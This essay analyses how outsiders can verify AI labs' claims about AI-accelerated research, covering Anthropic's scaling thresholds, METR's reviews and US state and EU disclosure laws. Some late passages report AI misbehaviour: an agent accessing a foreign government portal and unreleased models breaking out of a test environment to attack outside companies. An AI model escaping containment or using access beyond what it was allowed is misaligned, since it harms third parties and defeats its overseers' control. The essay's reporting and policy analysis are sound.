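The result can be misleading even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose Anthropic's models have recently gained 19 points a year on its capability index. If an analyst at the company compares this with an earlier average of 10 points a year, the pace has risen 1.9-fold. If she compares it with the fastest earlier stretch, say 12 points a year, it has risen 1.6-fold. She must also decide whether to include the newest models, whose scores are the least certain. She could defend any of these choices, but she knows which answer would cause her employer the least trouble. Outsiders who read only "not yet" can't see which choices she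 made.

### The threshold and what follows from crossing it

The 2025 version of the RSP already used a doubling in the rate of progress as a threshold. It measured progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Anthropic would reach the threshold if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. The company put the average at about 35x a year, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000x.

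Anthropic changed the threshold in a version of the RSP that took effect in July 2026. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases it, the new threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that the cause plausibly be the automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

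A "fastest sustained rate" is harder to beat than an average rate, as the example of 19 points a year shows. It also leaves Anthropic to decide how long a "sustained" period must be and when AI began to contribute "much". Because the first condition uses the word "expect", a confident forecast of a doubling by Anthropic would meet it before the doubling happened. The second condition is easier to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible cause.

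Anthropic had already weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold in February 2026, when it adopted version 3 of the RSP. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches the acceleration threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

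The weaker consequences also reduce the conflict of interest. A company that must stop work when it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to deny crossing it. If crossing only leads to more security work and some bad publicity, the company has much less reason to deny it, but the threshold also protects the public less.

Most of the checks on Anthropic's decision are inside the company. Version 3 requires executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members, to approve major advances in capability. The trust may ask for an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude also reviews the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Claude might well catch mistakes,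 but it is the company's product and the subject of the assessment.

Other labs have similar thresholds. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, warned of a model that improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. OpenAI set two thresholds for this danger in the April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind set one for acceleration in its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

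| Policy | What counts as crossing | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
| OpenAI, "High", 2025 | Help equal to giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical", 2025 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time for several months | Progress in 2024 |
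| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Substantially faster progress because of AI | Historical rates, with no figure given |

A lab whose progress had become three times as fast would be over Anthropic's threshold and probably over Google DeepMind's, depending on what Google means by "substantially", but below the speed in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level describes help to individual researchers, which a lab could reach long before its overall pace doubled. OpenAI has said that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level, but the companies' announcements can't be compared directly because their thresholds differ.

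Even a doubling of overall progress may come late for an early warning. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must help researchers before that happens. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Compute would still contribute one, so algorithms would have to contribute three, and researchers would have to improve them three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute twice as much as compute, the required speedup is 2.5 times.

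Better algorithms in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

research speed = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5.

With the same experimental compute, tripling research speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra at first allows for about four to nine times. She then raises her guess to around ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must keep providing more labour to hold the new pace.

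Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and far above the 2.5 that her colleague Thomas Kwa estimated from code output in early 2026. If she is even roughly right, a company that waits for progress to double will by then have researchers working several times as fast as before.

### Reasons to report less, and reasons to report more

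Competition gives Anthropic a reason to report a low figure for its own acceleration, since a high one strengthens the case for slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

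Anthropic also has financial commitments to meet. Calvin's list of complaints includes deals for $500 billion of compute. A company with commitments that large needs fast-growing revenue, which a long pause would put at risk.

The planned stock listing could push the figure up or down. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the listing could be the largest ever. Investors might pay more for a company whose models are improving twice as fast as before, or less if they expect the speed-up to bring delays and new laws. American law also punishes companies that mislead investors about important risks, which may be one reason Anthropic was more direct in its filing. Cotra reports that Anthropic warned there that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold.

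Anthropic can also strengthen its reputation for safety by publishing uncomfortable findings about itself, but it looks less careful if it doubles its pace while asking the industry to slow down.

A high figure can also be politically useful. Amodei wants Congress to limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and evidence of rapid acceleration makes that request more urgent. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for labs that can afford large legal teams would let established companies shut out newcomers. Someone who accepts his argument might suspect Anthropic of exaggerating its acceleration.

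Readers therefore have to treat the company's figure as less informative than the same figure from someone with nothing at stake. They can't correct for the conflict of interest by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Anthropic's conduct counts in its favour. In a reply to Calvin that thezvi discusses, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that they were costly but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The company also invited METR to check a claim that few outsiders could have challenged. These are good reasons to trust Anthropic more than a company that had done none of this, although its next decision may cost it more than these did.

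### METR's review of the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, the first under version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research, in AI or any other field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

The evidence included a survey in which Anthropic's staff judged what the model could do. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging a model's abilities. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

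In a small survey, counting a missing answer as a "no" matters less than the size of the sample. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and nine say no and one doesn't answer. Reporting ten noes makes the result look slightly firmer than it is, and the difference is larger if the tenth person would have said yes. But even with no yeses among the ten, the share of a large workforce who would say yes could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With one yes, it could be 39%. Either way, the sample is too small to rule out substantial support for "yes".

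METR also found that Anthropic's reasoning had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research considerably before then. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving faster at that time.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence when anyone can buy the model, but it would be much weaker evidence for an unreleased model, because only the company's staff could report what it had done.

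METR wrote two versions of its review because Anthropic planned to revise its risk report in response. METR recommends the original, which covers the report as first submitted. Even in the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found the support for the report's conclusion inadequate.

The review came out on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. It helped readers judge Anthropic's methods, but it came too late to help anyone decide how to handle the company's best model.

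### What Anthropic told the public and METR in August

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August report. In the public version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

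According to Brinsa, METR also calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator, using figures in the private report. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's broader judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

"Not yet" may have been an honest best guess, but it sounded much more certain than it was. Suppose the central estimate was 1.9, with a two-thirds chance that the true value was within 0.3 of it. The true value would then have about a 37% chance of being above 2. Lowering the central estimate to 1.8, because Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, still leaves about a 25% chance. A reader who knew this would probably want the safeguards for a doubling in place already.

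The public sentence is harder to interpret because it and the July threshold seem to use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the sentence as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while the July threshold compares progress with an earlier period. METR's figures for October imply that AI made research only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. On those figures, Anthropic could have correctly stated that AI had not doubled its research speed, even though its models were improving twice as fast as before. But this doesn't explain the difference between the two August reports, because Anthropic's private remark was about the same factor of 2.

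The usual defence of redactions is also weak here, because Anthropic could have published that remark and still kept the reasoning behind it private.

In its second review, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. But if the models had crossed the threshold by July, the public report had delayed the warning.

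Anthropic did report other bad news in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also had no plans to release a model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, although it wasn't slowing development broadly. Keeping that model from customers would not have slowed research if Anthropic's own staff could use it.

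Someone who followed the public statements in order would have had trouble working out where Anthropic stood:

| Statement | Audience | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Everyone | Less than 2x |
| Private risk report, August | METR | Just under 2x, plausibly more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 documentation, September | Everyone | At least 1.5x |
| Filing for the stock listing, autumn | Investors and the public | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
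| METR's assessment, November | Everyone | About 2x by October |

The September figure of "at least 1.5x" didn't contradict the private report, since it would be true at 1.97x as well as at 1.5x. But it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold, and only the filing made that clear.

Cotra has read METR's published assessment and the RSP, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's figure of about 2 supports her on the first condition, but its margin of error extends down to 1.3, and its baseline may not have been the fastest earlier rate. The second condition seems easier to satisfy, since METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The public evidence therefore makes a crossing likely but not certain. In the statement ETV Bharat reprinted, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic's forthcoming report on its pace would also explain where the company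 stood relative to the RSP.

### How independent METR is

METR takes donations instead of payment for its assessments, so Anthropic can't threaten to withhold a fee. But METR still depends on AI companies in other ways. It acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens (the units companies use to measure and charge for model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An independent lab might be unable to afford the same use at market prices.

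The need to be invited back probably puts stronger pressure on an evaluator. METR lists at least seven projects in partnership with companies between October 2025 and August 2026, four of them on Anthropic alone. Even without a warning, an evaluator knows that if it offends a company, it can lose its access and with it much of its usefulness to the public.

METR's record suggests it has resisted this pressure fairly well. In May it published harsh criticism of Anthropic's February report. By August Anthropic had given it far more access than before, and in November METR contradicted the company's public account of how much Anthropic's own work had accelerated.

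An organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI could also face the opposite pressure, because finding one attracts attention and perhaps donations. But METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they don't seem to have gone looking for the result they found.

A company that controls the evidence and the terms of publication can influence a review even if the evaluator is independent. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores. It could check whether the scores were consistent with each other, but it couldn't rerun the tests.

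Publication terms have also varied between METR's projects:

| Project | What METR agreed to | What was missing from the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, spring 2026 | Redactions by the companies | Little that mattered to the conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | A veto for Anthropic, and redactions | Nothing |
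| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Redactions of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose the veto in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic didn't use it or redact anything, and METR changed only some wording and a few points of method after the company commented.

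A company that can veto publication can bias the public record without editing any review. If it commissions ten reviews and blocks the two most critical, the other eight can still be published with a truthful statement that nobody redacted them. To detect this, readers would need a list of every review that was started, including those never published. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a METR review, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected future work to have different terms.

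### What Boeing's 737 MAX can and can't show

Aircraft certification is a well-documented example of a manufacturer helping to judge its own product. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it had a large financial interest in whether the FAA would require pilots of older 737s to train in a simulator before flying the new aircraft. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required.

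While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a piece of software called MCAS much more power to push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings later set off the software on two of the aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 a US House committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that letting Boeing employees act for the regulator had created conflicts of interest.

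Like Anthropic, Boeing had the best data on its own product and stood to lose from an unwelcome answer. In both cases, a less worrying account reached people who needed the full one. But METR did receive Anthropic's private report, and nobody has shown that Anthropic deceived it. METR's staff also don't work for the company they assess, unlike the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

The more serious difference between the two cases is who makes the decision. The FAA had bad information, but it still decided whether pilots needed simulator training, under rules that Boeing couldn't rewrite. The agency could refuse to certify an aircraft, and after the second crash it grounded the MAX for twenty months. METR can publicly disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic makes the decision and can change the definition.

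Aircraft makers also learn about some of their mistakes from crashes, which nobody can dispute. Investigators could trace the 737 MAX crashes to MCAS and compare how it actually behaved with what Boeing had told the FAA. If the acceleration from Anthropic's models passed a factor of 2 in July, no visible event showed it.

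## What laws and government bodies can find out

No American agency certifies frontier AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish safety documents and send some information to the state. The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator stronger powers, including demanding documents and testing models. None of the four laws requires a lab to report how fast its research is moving, but each gives officials an indirect way to learn something about it.

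### Models that never leave the company

Stix and colleagues' 2025 report for Apollo Research examined more than 20 laws and bills from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. On that reading, rules about deployment would also apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use.

Three state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words. The three unreleased models that METR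 learned of at Anthropic would therefore not require such a report while only Anthropic's staff used them.

Other parts of the state laws do cover internal models. A model counts as a frontier model once its developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train it, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from its own use of its models. The framework has to describe how the company reviews those risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally. None of the laws defines "extensively", so each company can decide how much use that means.

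### Quarterly reports on internal use

The state laws also require large developers to send the government a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state emergency management agency in Illinois.

These summaries are the closest thing in American law to a regular report on what happens inside a lab, but they may contain nothing about research speed. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that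 escapes its developer's or user's control.

Suppose a lab's agents double the speed of its research in one quarter. If its staff conclude that the agents are still very unlikely to cause an incident of that kind, the lab can truthfully report a low risk and leave out the doubling. And because the duty is to summarise "any assessment", a lab that hasn't studied its own acceleration has no assessment of it to summarise.

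California's legislators had considered making more of this public. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a late amendment to SB 53 replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. The late amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

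The three states differ in what officials can do with the summaries:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who can change the quarterly schedule | The developer, in writing | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, if the agency agrees |
| Express power to pass summaries to other governments or agencies | No | Yes | No |
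| Public access to the summaries | No | No | No |
| Annual public report | Incidents only, from 2027 | Incidents and anything relevant to model safety, from 2028 | Incidents and anything relevant to model safety, from 2029 |

New York's version seems the most useful for tracking AI research. Its office can compare summaries from several labs, share them with federal officials, and mention a general trend in its annual report without naming a company. California's office must limit the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. That reduces the risk of leaks, but few people with relevant expertise will read them as a result.

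None of the three laws gives state officials an express right to enter a lab, question its researchers or run their own tests on an unreleased model. An official who doubts a summary can ask the company about it, but has no independent evidence to check it against.

Officials in New York may be able to ask for more. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statute lists only owners, addresses and contacts, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the office can also make rules. It might try to require figures such as the share of research that AI leads. A company could argue in court that the legislature meant the statement to identify developers, and that the office can't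 use a registration form to inspect their research.

### How a company's own promises become enforceable

The state laws let each developer choose the thresholds in its framework, but then require it to follow them. The laws therefore have some force over research speed if a developer has set a threshold for it. For example, if a developer's framework promised extra security once AI had doubled the pace of its research, the developer would break the law by reaching that pace without adding the security.

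The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. This rule would be hard to apply to claims about acceleration. Anthropic's August 2026 risk reports, for example, put the speed-up below a factor of 2 in public but allowed for more in private. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could probably rely on that exemption when reporting a speed-up below 2 if its central estimate was also below 2, even if it left out the uncertainty.

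A developer can also avoid the problem by leaving a threshold for acceleration out of its framework. None of the three laws requires one, and a legal duty to keep its promises gives a cautious company a reason to make fewer of them. The developer can also keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework it publishes for legal purposes, and it can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

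The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill the Illinois General Assembly considered had the same limits as New York's. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every half hour. Bad publicity and the cost of a court case would probably worry a large lab more than the fine.

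Employees may be a better source than official documents. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes in a 2026 report that these protections could apply to dangers from automated AI research. But they cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that agents now run most of her team's experiments may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation. Illinois has similar protections. The RAISE Act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

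### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that made it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York require a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". A developer could comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. An earlier version of California's law, SB 53, would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give auditing firms time to develop, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law dropped that requirement.

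From January 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

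Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's task as checking compliance with the law and assessing the internal controls meant to ensure it. This is much narrower than METR's inspection of Anthropic. Suppose a company commits in its framework to survey its researchers every six months on how much AI speeds up their work. An auditor would check that the company held the survey and followed its own rules for acting on the result. The auditor could approve the company even if the survey was a very poor measure of the speedup, because the law doesn't set a standard for the measurement.

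The audit could still improve the evidence. The auditor has to describe her methods and the information she reviewed, so readers would learn whether the company keeps reliable records of its own progress. She could also check a quarterly summary against the assessment it is based on, which nobody outside the company has a legal right to do in California or New York.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may make her work on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copy documents. It then publishes a redacted report and sends the state a redacted copy. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials have no clear right to read the full version, so the auditor could be the only outsider who has seen all the evidence.

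The audits will also start late. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice their earlier pace, the 14 months from November 2026 to January 2028 will equal about 28 months of progress at the earlier pace. The first reports will come some time after that.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

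It's less clear that the Act covers models used only inside a lab. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The recitals, which explain how to interpret the Act, exclude a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, isn't essential for providing a product or service to others, and doesn't affect people's rights.

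A lab could argue that a model that helps write the code for its successor is part of research and development, so the Act doesn't apply until the successor goes on sale. The Commission could reply that the internal model has become essential to the lab's products, especially if it also maintains the systems that serve customers. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes the organisation's memo on the arguments for including internal deployment, along with possible exceptions and objections. The argument for inclusion seems fairly strong for a model that does everyday work across the whole company, but weaker for one that a small team uses only in experiments.

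The Commission doesn't have to settle this question before it investigates a lab that sells any powerful model in Europe. Its AI Office can request documents about that model and any other information it needs to judge the developer's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It may request access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion would put its maximum fine at about $135 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

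The Commission has begun with requests for information. It can use them to obtain records that no benchmark would reveal, but the requests must relate to compliance with the Act. A lab might have to explain how it assessed the risk that a released model could escape human control. It could object to a request for all its figures on research speed, since the Act doesn't regulate that speed.

Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk that they place on the market. The code lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities to consider when looking for such risks. This makes it more relevant to acceleration than the state laws, but it covers what a model can do, which is a poor guide to the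 lab's overall pace.

The four laws compare as follows:

| Law | Internal-only models | Research automation or pace | Who receives non-public information | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Disputed | Automation as a model capability, under the code | The AI Office | The AI Office and experts it appoints |
| California | Yes, through frameworks and quarterly summaries | Only if the developer includes it | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody with a right of inspection |
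| New York | Yes, if the model is developed or operates partly in the state | Only if the developer includes it, unless new rules add it | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody with a right of inspection |
| Illinois | Yes, through quarterly summaries from 2027 and frameworks from 2028 | Only if the developer includes it | Emergency management agency and attorney general | An auditor whom the developer hires |

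The Institute for Progress found that California and New York require no disclosures specific to automated research. It pointed to a pending bill in Congress that would require reports on internal models able to speed up AI research considerably.

### What public institutes can measure

A law that lets officials request data is of little use if they can't interpret what they receive. Three public bodies have the most relevant expertise: the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. All three can test models for dangerous abilities, but none is known to track the speed of research inside the labs.

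Only the AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. AISI and CAISI depend on agreements with companies, which have given both institutes access to some models before release. An institute can estimate how fast capabilities are improving by running the same tests on each new model, much as Epoch AI does with public models. Early access would let it notice a change of pace sooner, but it would miss any model the company didn't submit.

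Government bodies' money and staff vary widely. In 2025 AISI advertised a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, many of them lawyers and policy specialists. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. OpenAI's research and development expenses were $19 billion in 2025, more than 200 times AISI's budget.

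An institute can measure a lab's pace without matching the lab's spending, though. METR's team at Anthropic was small enough that AISI could probably spare one of the same size. AISI would also need the kind of internal records and interviews that Anthropic gave METR. Its main obstacle is therefore access, which a larger budget wouldn't provide.

The Institute for Progress argues that the federal government doesn't have the institutions to keep up with signs of research automation. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) far more money and let it place its own staff inside the labs. The staff placements would help more than the money with measuring the labs' pace.

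New York is building its capacity from almost nothing. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the office that will carry out the RAISE Act. More staff were due in the following months, and financial regulators with technology experience were already helping. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the state attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

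The new office will soon receive summaries from several labs every quarter. People who have never worked on frontier models will find these hard to judge. For example, an official who read that agents now complete half of a lab's research tasks would need to know which tasks and who had judged the results. The Binghamton centre could help answer such questions if the office shares the summaries with it.

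### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor with full access could learn a great deal about the pace of a lab's research. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it does not oblige companies to study acceleration or publish what their auditors find. It would be a useful source of information only if the companies agreed on what the auditors should measure and let them report the results.

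The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power to obtain evidence. It can demand internal documents and testimony, and can go to court if a company refuses. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC could in principle obtain the records that METR saw, as well as those that Anthropic refused to give METR.

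The FTC's job is to prevent unfair competition and the deception of consumers, so it has little reason to estimate how fast AI research is progressing. It might look at acceleration if it suspected a company of misleading customers about safety, but the public would usually learn the details only from a lawsuit, a settlement or a report. In January 2024 the FTC ordered several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to hand over information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Its staff published their findings a year later. Research speed may change twice in that time, so evidence about it could be out of date when published.

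Investor-protection laws have so far led to a clearer public statement about AI-accelerated research than AI safety laws have. That statement is in Anthropic's filing for its stock listing.

### An incident that OpenAI reported late

Even a simple fact can take months to reach the government concerned. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access.

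California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. If California's deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it had discovered the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline even if it had discovered the access on 31 August.

But the incident probably wouldn't have counted under any of the three laws. Most of their categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent may enter a government website without causing such harm or deceiving its developer.

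The same problem arose in a more serious case in July, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Progress concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Disclosure might be required if breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer, but that is open to argument, so officials have little assurance that they will hear of the next such case.

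A report to California might not have reached Australia anyway. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the state's legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

Shorter deadlines also would not have reduced the delay between June and August, because the deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident. A duty to report acceleration would have the same weakness. Nobody sees research speed double on a particular day, so a company could spend months checking its figures before deciding it had anything to report.

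### The case against wider powers

Some critics object to the cost of complying. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for administering their laws, and each new duty requires lawyers, engineers and auditors. Different rules in each state would waste far more effort than one good national rule. The costs matter most to smaller companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, but only about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in spring 2026. The threshold protects start-ups from most of these duties, and a report on research speed could use figures that labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI already collect.

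Leaks are a more serious concern. A government file explaining how a lab doubled the speed of its research would be valuable to the lab's competitors and to foreign intelligence services. Each additional regulator with a copy increases the risk. If five offices each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. Regulators can reduce the risk by collecting totals and rates while leaving technical methods at the lab, where inspectors can read them without taking copies. Illinois already lets developers impose such conditions on auditors. The Institute for Progress argues that leading companies in America and China probably already know most of the general technical measures, though it would keep some breakthroughs out of public documents.

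A regulator could also misuse its powers. Officials might demand records from a company that had criticised the government, or write rules that suited the largest labs. Avoiding this danger is one of the Institute for Progress's five tests for new policies. The institute wants labs to publish much more about research automation, but it would leave most of this disclosure voluntary and limit legal duties mainly to risk management. Critics can fairly reply that labs are least likely to volunteer the figures that would cause them the most trouble.

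The state laws limit misuse by officials partly by giving them few powers. An attorney general has to sue to collect the main fines, so a judge can reject a weak case. Legislators could give officials access to a lab's figures without letting them decide which models it may train. An agency with only that access couldn't shut a company down, though it could still harass the company with requests.

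The last objection is that wider powers would slow American labs while Chinese developers, some of them only months behind, carried on. Reporting alone should take very little time. None of the four laws makes a lab wait for officials to approve its safety work before it trains a model or uses it internally. A team of five could prepare a quarterly report while hundreds of researchers kept working. The objection is much stronger against rules that make a lab pause once its pace passes a limit, because a foreign competitor could use the pause to catch up. Some opponents of reporting may fear that it would lead to such rules, and they may be right, since officials can't enforce a limit on research speed until they can measure it.

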